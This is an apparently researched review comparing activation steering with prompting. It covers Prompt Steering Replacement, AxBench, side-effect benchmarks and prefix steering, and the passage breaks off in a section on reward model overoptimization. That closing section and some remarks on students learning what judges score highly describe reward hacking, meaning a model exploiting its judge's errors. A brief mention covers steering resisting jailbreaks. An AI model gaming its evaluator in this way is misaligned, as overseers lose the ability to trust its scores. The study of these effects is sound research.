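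## Activation steering trained on a prompt's successes

Context distillation stores a prompt in the model's weights, where an operator can't easily turn it up, turn it down or remove it. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can do all three while the model runs. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) distills a prompt into activation steering. Unlike context distillation, it trains the student only on responses in which the prompt worked. On personality traits, the student scored higher than its prompt on all three models tested, though by a wide margin on only one. On formatting instructions, the prompt mostly scored higher.

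### A prompt's effect on each token

When the same response runs through the model with and without the prompt, the activations at response token $i$ in a given layer are related by

$$\mathbf{A}_i^{\text{prompt}} = \mathbf{A}_i + \Delta_i$$

where $\mathbf{A}_i$ is the activations without the prompt and $\Delta_i$ is the prompt's effect. In this sense, prompting is already a form of activation steering, but one that the model computes for itself in a complicated way.

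Heyman and Vandeputte measure $\Delta_i$ in two ways. The accumulated effect is everything the prompt has changed up to a given layer. The local effect is what one layer adds. To isolate it, they give that layer prompted activations from the layer below but remove its access to the prompt.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector with the same strength at every token. It could reproduce a prompt's effect exactly if $\Delta_i$ always had the same direction and size, but the size clearly varies. When a prompt made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic, its effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. It tended to be strongest at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. The effect also varied across layers. Layers where the prompt added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers where it acted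 more broadly.

### How the replacement works

PSR keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary. A small probe reads each token's activations and decides how much of the steering vector to add:

$$\mathbf{A}'_i = \mathbf{A}_i + \alpha\,\lambda(\mathbf{A}_i)\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \lambda(\mathbf{A}_i) = \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering vector, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and $\alpha$ is the overall steering coefficient. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}_i + b$ is 2.5 at one token and −0.7 at the next, with $\alpha = 1$ the student adds $2.5\,\mathbf{z}$ at the first and nothing at the second. Each steered layer needs only two vectors and one number, all learned from data.

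A token's own activations may indicate how strongly the prompt would affect it, because a response token can take in information from the prompt only through attention, and how much it takes in depends partly on those activations. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

The single-layer version of PSR steers at one layer and is meant to reproduce the prompt's whole accumulated effect there. Even if the assumptions hold, it can match the prompt perfectly only if the prompt has no further influence in later layers. The all-layer version has a separate vector and probe at every layer, and each pair acts on activations that the earlier pairs have already changed.

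Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training losses. The first is the mean squared error between the student's activations and the prompted ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{l} \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbf{A}_l^{\text{student}},\, \mathbf{A}_l^{\text{prompt}}\big)$$

The sum covers every layer for the all-layer version, and the steered layer and all later ones for the single-layer version. Including the later layers discourages a change that looks right where the student makes it but leads the rest of the model astray. The second loss ignores the activations and rewards the student for giving high probability to the text that the prompted model wrote:

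$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LL}} = -\sum_i \log p_{\text{student}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the question without the prompt and $y_i$ is the response's $i$th token. Both losses usually come with a small penalty that applies when the probe's outputs over a whole text sum to less than 1. Without it, the probe could settle on zero everywhere and stop learning.

During training, $\alpha$ is the judge's score for the trait in that response, from 0 to 1. If a response scores 0.8 and the prompt's effect on one of its tokens has size 4, the student learns a strength of 5 for that token, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the student's effect on that token has size 5, which is larger than the prompt's. On traits, setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore targets a full score rather than the prompt's typical score.

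### Results on personality traits

For the traits, Heyman and Vandeputte used an automated pipeline from Persona Vectors, a 2025 study of personality traits in language models. For each trait, the pipeline supplies 20 training questions, 20 test questions, five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. The model answered every training question ten times under each instruction, which gave 1,000 responses meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show its opposite. They removed responses that scored below 0.5 on coherence and those whose trait score was on the wrong side of 0.5. They found that training only on the responses that showed the trait was enough.

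They tuned the method's settings on two traits, apathy and humour, and tested it on three others: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Keeping the tuning traits separate from the test traits removes one common source of inflated results.

A steered model can nearly always show more of a trait if its text is allowed to be less coherent. To compare the methods fairly, the experimenters searched for the $\alpha$ at which each student's responses were as coherent as the prompted model's. They then estimated the trait score at that $\alpha$ from the scores at the nearest settings above and below it. The table gives these estimates out of 100, averaged over the three traits.

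| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, constant strength, difference of averages | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant strength, squared error | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, PSR, squared error | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant strength, squared error | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, PSR, log-likelihood | 94.4 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
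| All layers, PSR, squared error | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The all-layer PSR trained on squared error is the only method that beats the prompt on all three models. It leads by 1.0 and 0.7 points on the two Llama models and by 12.3 points on Qwen.

Each average is based on 600 responses, ten to each of 20 questions for each of three traits. If every response either succeeded or failed, and all were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points for the smaller Llama model, 1.1 for the larger one and 2.4 for Qwen. The two Llama results are therefore ties. The student's lead on Qwen is about five standard errors, but ten responses to the same question are not independent. In the worst case, where all ten succeed or fail together, the lead would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The true figure is probably in between, so the student most likely outperformed the prompt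 on Qwen.

Varying the strength by token adds between 9 and 25 points over constant strength when the student steers one layer, but it matters much less when the student steers all layers. With all layers, constant steering does better than PSR on the smaller Llama model and beats the prompt on two of the three models. Most of the improvement over older steering methods therefore comes from steering every layer and training on the prompt's activations.

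The single-layer PSR also scores higher than the prompt on two models when its coherence is allowed to fall to 80 out of 100, reaching 98.8 on the larger Llama model and 83.3 on Qwen. This comparison favors the PSR because the prompted responses were more coherent than 80. We can infer this from the students' scores, which all drop when the coherence target moves from 80 to the prompt's level.

### Results on format instructions

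The second benchmark, IFEval, has instructions such as answering without commas, putting the response in quotation marks or including a certain number of sections. A script checks whether the response complies. Heyman and Vandeputte kept $\alpha$ at 1 instead of searching for the best value. They again trained only on compliant responses, and they removed incoherent ones unless that would have left fewer than 20 examples. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, averaged over twelve instruction types. It includes only the students trained on log-likelihood, which usually did better on this benchmark.

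| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| One layer, PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant strength | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt plus one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

No student consistently beats the prompt, and on Gemma-2-9B the best one scores almost 14 points lower. This is partly because five of the twelve types contain a detail that changes from case to case, such as how many sections to write or which phrase to end on. A student uses the same vector for "multiple sections" whether the user wants two or three.

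Heyman and Vandeputte report the averages again without these five types. Since both averages give every type equal weight, one can work out the accuracy on the five that they left out:

| | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven types without a variable detail: prompt | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |
| Seven types without a variable detail: all-layer PSR | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
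| Five types with a variable detail: prompt | 79 | 65 | 60 | 86 |
| Five types with a variable detail: all-layer PSR | 55 | 56 | 50 | 63 |

On the seven simpler types, the student beats the prompt by 5 to 11 points on three of the four models, and its responses on those three are slightly more coherent. This may be the best evidence in the study that a distilled prompt can be more reliable than the original, because a reliable script scored the responses and nobody adjusted the steering strength to suit the test. Leaving out the other five types is reasonable, since the student had no way to receive the missing detail, but an operator who needs exactly three sections still has to use a prompt.

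Combining the prompt with steering works better than using either alone. Adding the single-layer student to the prompt raised compliance by 7 to 24 points and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. The other steering methods also improved on the prompt when combined with it, except for all-layer constant steering on Gemma-2-9B. The combination also did better than the prompt alone on the five types with a variable detail, probably because the prompt supplies the detail and the steering makes the model less likely to neglect the instruction.

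In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box, as these models tend to do anyway, or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control for the plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompts are less effective when they go against a model's habits, which may help explain why models neglect some instructions. If they are right, steering helps most when the instruction is simple and the habit is strong.

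### What a single direction leaves out

The format results suggest a more general limit. At each layer, PSR can vary how far it moves the activations but not in which direction. Suppose a prompt shifts half of the tokens by one unit in one direction and the other half by one unit at right angles to it. A student that steers along the first direction can reproduce half of the shifts perfectly but misses the rest. If it steers along the diagonal between the two, it can capture half of the squared length of every shift. Even when the probe sets the best strength for each token, any direction between the two leaves the same total error, half of the squared size of the prompt's effect, and no other direction does better.

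For several format instructions, training hardly reduced the squared error, which Heyman and Vandeputte take as a sign that a single direction could not represent the prompt's effect. This also explains why the log-likelihood loss did better on this benchmark. It doesn't require the student to match activations it can't produce, so training can find some other change that yields the right text. The two researchers propose allowing several directions per layer as a next step.

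The same problem affects personality traits and similar concepts to some extent. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with and without each of 20 concepts, including sycophancy, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, using five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. On average over three models, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in the direction of the difference, the wording of the instruction for 16%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 42%. A humorous answer about taxes may therefore require a different change in activations from a humorous answer about cooking, and an average direction is a compromise between them.

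This variation affects how well steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured it for 36 behaviours, using 250 pairs of prompts for each. It found that steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way when the activation differences were closer to the average direction.

Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason why longer prompts should be harder to copy. An attention head computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key from every earlier token to set how much it reads from each. Under certain conditions, some change to one existing token always gives the head exactly the output that adding one prompt token would. But that change is tailored to one query, and it works for other queries only if they differ from the first in directions that leave the relevant comparisons unchanged. With a single prompt token,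 all but one or two directions qualify. Each further prompt token can add a new key and rule out another direction, which makes the match more fragile.

They tested this on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples, and the error did tend to grow with the length of the prompt and with the number of tokens steered by the same vector. The proof covers one layer at a time and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it does not show how quickly a student's behaviour deteriorates. But it suggests that a system prompt of several paragraphs would be much harder to replace than an instruction to be sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte's method covers only single instructions.

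### Whether the filter explains the gain

The theory of success conditioning makes it plausible that the filter lets the student surpass the prompt, but Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments don't test this. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a student trained on unfiltered responses or give the number of responses the filter removed.

The average trait score puts a rough limit on that number. A response that fails the trait filter scores below 50 out of 100, so the percentage of such responses can be at most twice the average shortfall from 100. If the training responses scored about as well as the test responses, the trait filter removed at most 9% of them for the larger Llama model, 17% for the smaller one and 57% for Qwen. The coherence filter may have removed some more. Qwen, for which the trait filter could have removed the most, also had the largest gain, as one would expect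 if filtering caused it. However, Qwen's prompt also left the most room for improvement of any kind.

The students provide better evidence, because they all trained on filtered data. With the log-likelihood loss, the all-layer PSR did worse than the prompt on two of the three models, by 13.4 points on the larger Llama model and 5.9 on Qwen, so filtering alone is not enough to beat the prompt.

The squared-error student beat the prompt, but if the filter were the main cause, we would expect the log-likelihood student to have done so instead. The filter ought to matter most for the log-likelihood loss, which trains the student to write the text it sees, so a failed response would train it to fail. The squared-error loss trains the student to reproduce how the prompt shifts the activations. Even when the prompted model writes a reply that isn't sycophantic, the instruction is still present and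 may still push the activations towards sycophancy, so training on a failed response could have much the same effect as training on a successful one.

Filtering the training records can improve a student model. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), an agent trained on filtered records completed 41.5% of web tasks, against 37.0% for one trained on all the records. For steering, the most useful comparison is in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues wanted to stop a small reasoning model from using its limited space on needless reflection. An earlier method had built a steering vector from the points where words such as "wait" suggested that the model was starting to reflect or change its approach.

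Zhuang and colleagues checked 541 such points by having the model continue ten times from just before each one. The behaviour returned in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 points. They built one vector from all 541 points, one from the 36 stable points, and five from random sets of 36. The table shows how many of 500 mathematics problems the model solved with each vector under a tight length limit.

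| Steering vector built from | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2 |
| All 541 points | 42.6 |
| Random sets of 36 points (average) | 42.5 |
| The 36 stable points | 49.6 |

The random sets show that the gain came from which points the filter kept, and that having fewer points made no difference. The advantage is probably a little inflated, because Zhuang and colleagues chose the cut-off of eight in ten by comparing results on the same 500 problems. Their filter selects moments when a behaviour is stable, while PSR's selects successful responses, so the result doesn't carry over directly to PSR.

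The same design would work for PSR, with one student trained on all the responses, one on the successes, and several on random subsets as large as the set of successes. The students trained on unfiltered responses would need a fixed $\alpha$ in training. If $\alpha$ remained equal to the judge's score, a response with a score near zero would require a very large steering strength to reproduce the prompt's effect.

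### How fair the comparison with prompting is

For the personality traits, the same judge filters the training data, sets the steering strength in training, and scores the results. A second judge, which scores coherence, helps filter the data and determines the $\alpha$ used to compare each student with the prompt. Unlike the prompted model, a student could therefore learn what these judges score highly as well as the trait itself.

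Scores also depend on the judge. Robertson and colleagues had three language models score the same 88,000 responses for how strongly they expressed a concept, and the average scores were 59, 48 and 40. The judges mostly agreed on which settings worked better, so these differences need not change which method scores highest, but a one-point lead on one judge's scale means little.

The search for the right $\alpha$ used the test questions, but this is less of a concern because it aimed to match the prompt's coherence rather than maximize the trait score. Still, it gave the student an adjustment that the prompt lacked. If a prompt produces very coherent but only mildly sycophantic responses, the natural remedy is to ask for more sycophancy, but the experimenters didn't rewrite the prompts or look for the best of the five instructions.

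Robertson and colleagues searched for the best steering layer and strength for each of their 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, scoring each result by the average of concept expression and coherence. They scored all five instructions for each concept the same way. The tuned steering averaged 87.2, compared with 86.0 for the average instruction and 89.3 for the best one. Steering beat the average instruction on ten concepts but the best instruction on only three. They chose both the steering settings and the best instruction using the test questions, and the steering search tried many more options, so this comparison does not favour the prompt.

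For the three traits in the PSR experiments, the figures are:

| Trait | Average instruction | Best of five instructions | Tuned steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 85.6 | 87.0 | 79.8 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 83.9 | 84.8 |
| Hallucination | 89.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 |

These results come from different models and a simpler steering method, so one can't subtract them from the PSR results. But they show that choosing a better instruction can add as much as six points, which is more than PSR's lead on either Llama model and about half its lead on Qwen. Robertson and colleagues also don't mention removing failed responses before averaging the activations. If they kept those responses, steering can beat an average prompt on half of the concepts without learning only from the prompt's successes.

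A steering vector can beat a prompt without being derived from one. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built vectors for the Big Five personality traits from a collection of texts that display each trait. They tuned the steering strength separately for each trait, while the prompt was a single short instruction to work the trait into the response. Steering scored 83.1, 86.3 and 82.4 on three models, and the prompt scored 75.2, 85.8 and 70.4. As with random weights in the studies of clinicians, there can be a gain even when the student does not learn from its supposed source. Here the gain may come from the tuned strength, the better data or the weakness of the prompt.

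The judge could also help the prompt directly. An operator could have the prompted model write several responses and keep the one that the judge likes best, a technique called best-of-n sampling. If one treats Qwen's score of 71.6 as a success rate and assumes independent attempts, the chance that at least one of two responses succeeds is

$$1 - 0.284^2 \approx 0.92$$

This is higher than the student's 83.9, but the real figure would be lower because attempts at the same question tend to fail together. Making a second attempt also doubles the computation needed to write each response, and judging adds more. The student uses the judge only during training, which is an advantage for a system that answers millions of questions.

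The results for the seven simple format types avoid most of these objections, since a script did the scoring and $\alpha$ stayed at 1, but the prompt was still an ordinary instruction that nobody had tried to improve.

### How faithful the student is to the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each student reproduces the prompt's effect inside the model. They ran the prompted model's responses through the steered model and computed

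$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|\Delta^{\text{prompt}} - \Delta^{\text{student}}\|}{\|\Delta^{\text{prompt}}\|}$$

A perfect copy has an error of 0, and an unsteered model has an error of 1. For reference, they compared the effects of different instructions for the same trait.

For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer PSR trained on squared error was the most faithful student. From the tenth layer onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted model's than those produced by another equivalent instruction. All-layer constant steering was nearly as faithful, apparently because later layers moved the changes to the right tokens. The single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they intervened, which is worse than not steering at all, but their errors fell below 1 in later layers. Other models and traits showed similar patterns.

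So the student that did best against the prompts on personality traits also copied them most closely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it succeeded by departing from the prompt to avoid its failures. But the measurement uses text that the prompted model wrote, so it can't show how the student behaves once it begins to write something else. A small difference at a decisive token could change the rest of a response.

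The comparison with equivalent instructions suggests that averaging also contributes to the gain. The student trains on responses to five instructions without seeing which one produced each response. Squared error is lowest when a prediction equals the average of the possible targets, so the student learns roughly the average effect of the five, except where the text hints at which instruction was used. Suppose each instruction's effect consists of a shared part and an independent deviation of size $s$. Two instructions then differ by about $\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 1.41s$, while the average of all five differs from any one of them by about $\sqrt{0.8}\,s \approx 0.89s$. The average would therefore be closer to each instruction than the instructions are to one another, as the student is.

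Averaging could also make the student better than the instructions it came from. If the shared part carries the trait and the deviations mostly disturb the text, a student without the deviations could express the trait more strongly at the same level of coherence. A regression improves on a clinician in the same way, without needing a filter. This would also explain why constant steering did so well when trained on squared error at all layers.

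The filter may also help by favouring the better instructions. If one instruction succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, the first supplies 64% of the filtered examples from the two. The student then learns more from the better instruction, but an operator could get much of the same benefit by using that instruction alone. One could separate these effects by training a student on each instruction by itself and comparing it with the same instruction used as a prompt. If the student still did better, neither averaging over instructions nor choosing among them could explain its lead.

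## Steering against prompting on broader tests

Three personality traits and twelve kinds of format instruction are a narrow basis for comparing steering with prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on hundreds of concepts, and prompting beat every steering method it tested. By 2026 several steering methods had matched or passed prompting's score, but tests of steering's side effects make that result look less impressive.

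### How AxBench scores a method

AxBench steers the two-billion- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, each at two layers. Each combination of model and layer has its own 500 concepts. These come from machine-written labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into parts people can interpret. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that work the concept into an answer to an unrelated instruction, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses.

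At test time, Gemma answers ten new instructions per concept. A model judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that only hints at the concept scores 1.5, and the same answer without the concept scores nothing.

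Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose each steering method's strength and the other five to score it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote one instruction per concept, with nothing to tune. Prompting averaged 0.894 over the four combinations, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, which learned its vector from the training responses. The usual difference of averages scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used supervision to select and label the autoencoder features. This brought them close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but LoRA's average of 0.615 was still well below prompting's.

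### How steering caught up

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained interventions on preferences between responses, so that the same intervention could promote or suppress a concept. This narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. When used to suppress a concept, steering also withstood jailbreaking attacks that defeated the prompt, which is some evidence that control through the activations is harder for hostile text to override.

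*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that takes a steering prompt and Gemma's activations on the user's question, and produces a steering vector for that pair. One network covers about 16,000 concepts. The table compares these methods with Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) at layer 20 of each model, or at several layers where the method allows it.

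| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Best steering method in the original benchmark | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Preference-trained vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Preference-trained low-rank edits | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| One layer, PSR, log-likelihood | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| All layers, constant strength, squared error | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, PSR, squared error | 0.871 | 1.120 |

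HyperSteer's leads over the prompt, 0.011 and 0.016, are too small to show that it is better. Heyman and Vandeputte, who broke the scores down by component, reported 0.720 and 1.054 for the same prompting baseline, so the baseline alone varies by about as much as those leads. HyperSteer was also trained on the concepts in this comparison. On 500 concepts held out of training, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while the prompt scored 0.762 and 1.091.

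The all-layer PSR leads by 0.140 on the smaller model and 0.045 on the larger one. Each score is based on 2,500 responses. Even if the scores varied as much as a scale from 0 to 2 allows, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.028, assuming the responses are independent. The lead is then about five standard errors on the smaller model and about 1.6 on the larger one, so the lead on the larger model could be due to chance.

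### Where the student gained and lost

The components show what the student traded for its lead:

| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all-layer PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all-layer PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

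The student improves only on concept presence, and on the smaller model its relevance fell by almost as much as concept presence rose. Under an ordinary average of the three components, the student's advantage disappears. The prompt scores 1.184 and the student 1.178 on the smaller model, and 1.348 and 1.347 on the larger one. The student wins under the harmonic mean because that score is zero for any answer without the concept, and the prompted model evidently left the concept out more often. The harmonic mean is a sensible way to score a test of steering, but an operator who mainly wants the question answered, with some attention to the concept, might well prefer the prompted model.

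It is also hard to treat this as a copy outperforming its original, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses the student learned from on AxBench. In the trait and format experiments, the prompted model wrote them. The squared-error student is still trained to match the activations that the prompt produces in Gemma, but Gemma computes those activations while processing a stronger model's text. The student therefore learned from examples in which the stronger model had already fit the concept into the answer, while the prompted baseline had to do that itself.

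The better teacher can't be the whole explanation, because other methods trained on the same responses still scored below the prompt. LoRA scored 0.641 and 0.602. Even the all-layer PSR scored only 0.690 and 0.827 when Heyman and Vandeputte trained it on the log-likelihood of the text, the loss that should benefit most from good writing. Matching the prompt's activations therefore seems to matter, but how much is unknown. One could measure this by training the student on prompted Gemma's own answers and scoring it on the same concepts. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so any bias toward its own style would favour the students.

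### Damage to other abilities

A model told to bring up bridges may still have to do algebra, but AxBench checks only whether its answers stay relevant and fluent. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They measured side effects on eleven things: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and wrongful refusal of harmless requests. They calculated each decline from the unsteered model as a fraction of the measure's scale, then averaged the eleven.

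The all-layer PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, while the other measures fell by an average of 11% and 12% of their range, respectively. Any steering method that raised concept expression more than prompting did also lowered the other measures more.

This result hardly depends on giving the eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both counts. Even when a few measures carried most of the weight, this held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. PSR may still be the better choice for some operators, because it can express a concept more strongly than the prompt does and they may accept the damage. Here too, the training data favoured the students, since the responses were written by DeepSeek-V3.2,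 a much larger model than either Gemma.

Yang and colleagues also tested vectors trained on English text with questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the prompt kept all of its gain in overall score, PSR kept 92% and HyperSteer 57%. HyperSteer still produced the concept as strongly as in English, but its loss of relevance doubled, from 0.34 to 0.72 points.

Steering can also make a model invent things. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by thirteen models. At high strengths, the models first made up facts that suited the target, such as good news in a summary meant to be positive, and then began repeating words associated with it. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about equal control in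 large ones. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, a prompt for optimism raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2.

Combining steering and prompting at moderate strength gave the best balance, as it did for format instructions. To produce the same shift in sentiment, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed a steering strength of about 0.5 with a suitable prompt and about 1.5 without one.

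### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for these with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. For each set they built difference-of-averages vectors for Llama-2-7B from 250 questions and tested them on 500 others. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards the answer that showed the behaviour by

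$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is that answer, $y^-$ is the other one, and a logit is the model's raw score for an answer before it becomes a probability.

Steering raised $m$ on average, whichever of the seven prompt formats was used to build the vector, but it lowered $m$ on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. A fall in $m$ doesn't always change the answer, since a model that drops from +3 to +2 still gives the same one. The share of answers that steering changed for the worse must therefore be smaller. Prompting may also lower $m$ on some questions, but the study doesn't report how often.

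The reversals matter for anyone who wants a steering vector to be reliable, meaning that it succeeds on more inputs. A large effect on half of the questions can produce a good average while the rest get worse.

### Which behaviours can be steered

It would help to know in advance which behaviours are like the 3% and which are like the 50%. Agreement between the activation differences is one sign. Braun and colleagues found another: steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap little along the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a simple measure of this separation on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

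$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and the denominator is the sum of the total variances within each group. If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a total variance of 10, the ratio is 16/20 = 0.8. If each group has a total variance of 40, the ratio is 16/80 = 0.2.

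Steerability here means how fast $m$ rises on new questions as the steering coefficient increases. Its correlation with the ratio was .76 overall and between .69 and .82 within each model, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. The correlation was still .74 with differences between datasets removed, so the ratio does more than separate easy topics from hard ones.

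A simulation suggests why the ratio works. Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known concept direction and added other features as noise. The ratio had a rank correlation of .91 with how well the difference of averages recovered that direction. A low ratio may therefore be a sign that averaging has not cancelled everything else that differed between the examples. An operator can compute the ratio from the training activations alone, before any steering. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and difference-of-averages vectors, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not check whether steering with a high-ratio vector degrades the model's writing.

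### Steering only the first tokens

Most steering methods change the activations at every token the model generates, which may be why they do so much damage. Zhu and Zhu's method, prefix steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

In one example, a user asks how to synthesise a dangerous opioid. After steering at a single token, the model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse without further steering. The effect can also appear much later. Brief steering at the start changed how models formatted the final answer to a mathematics problem, even after all the reasoning in between. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations, and they also depend on the text the model has already written. The experiments don't separate these two routes.

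Steering fewer tokens usually calls for a stronger push. Suppose an experimenter steers a set of tokens $S$ with strength $\lambda$ and wants to have the same effect on a later token by steering only token $j$. For a single attention head, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that the later token pays to token $i$. If it attends equally to five tokens steered at 0.1, a single token needs 0.5. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test with 100 examples, this strength came closest, of those they tried, to reproducing the attention output of full steering. It isn't necessarily the best strength to use, because a perfect imitation of full steering might do the same damage.

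Across four models and five tasks, prefix steering often kept much of the control that full steering gave and preserved more of the model's accuracy on a separate test. Steering with a strength that fades gradually or adapts to the text sometimes gave more control than prefix steering, but it did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

Whether steering beat prompting depended on the task. Steering gave stronger control over refusals of harmful requests and over plain-text answers, while prompts did well on sentiment and politeness. Prefix steering reduces the side effects that put steering behind prompting in Yang and colleagues' tests, but Zhu and Zhu measured those effects with only one benchmark per task, covering either general knowledge and reasoning or mathematics. They also used only difference-of-averages vectors. A PSR that acts only on the first few tokens might keep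 its stronger expression of a concept and lose less relevance, and the eleven side-effect measures would be a good way to test this.

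## Overfitting to the judge that selects the examples

If a judge mistakes some bad outputs for good ones, a student trained on its selections learns to produce them. Selecting more strictly can then make the student worse while the judge keeps giving it higher scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect, which they call overoptimization. Researchers also call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes.

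### A gold judge and its proxies

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labelers. Reward models are judges that give each output a score, and they usually learn from pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one. Here, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the better output in 100,000 pairs, and its scores were defined as the true quality. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's labels. They then selected outputs by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those outputs.

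They selected either by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the proxy score. In both cases they measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence of the new output distribution from the original one. For best-of-n, one can calculate this without knowing anything about the outputs. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. Before selection $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

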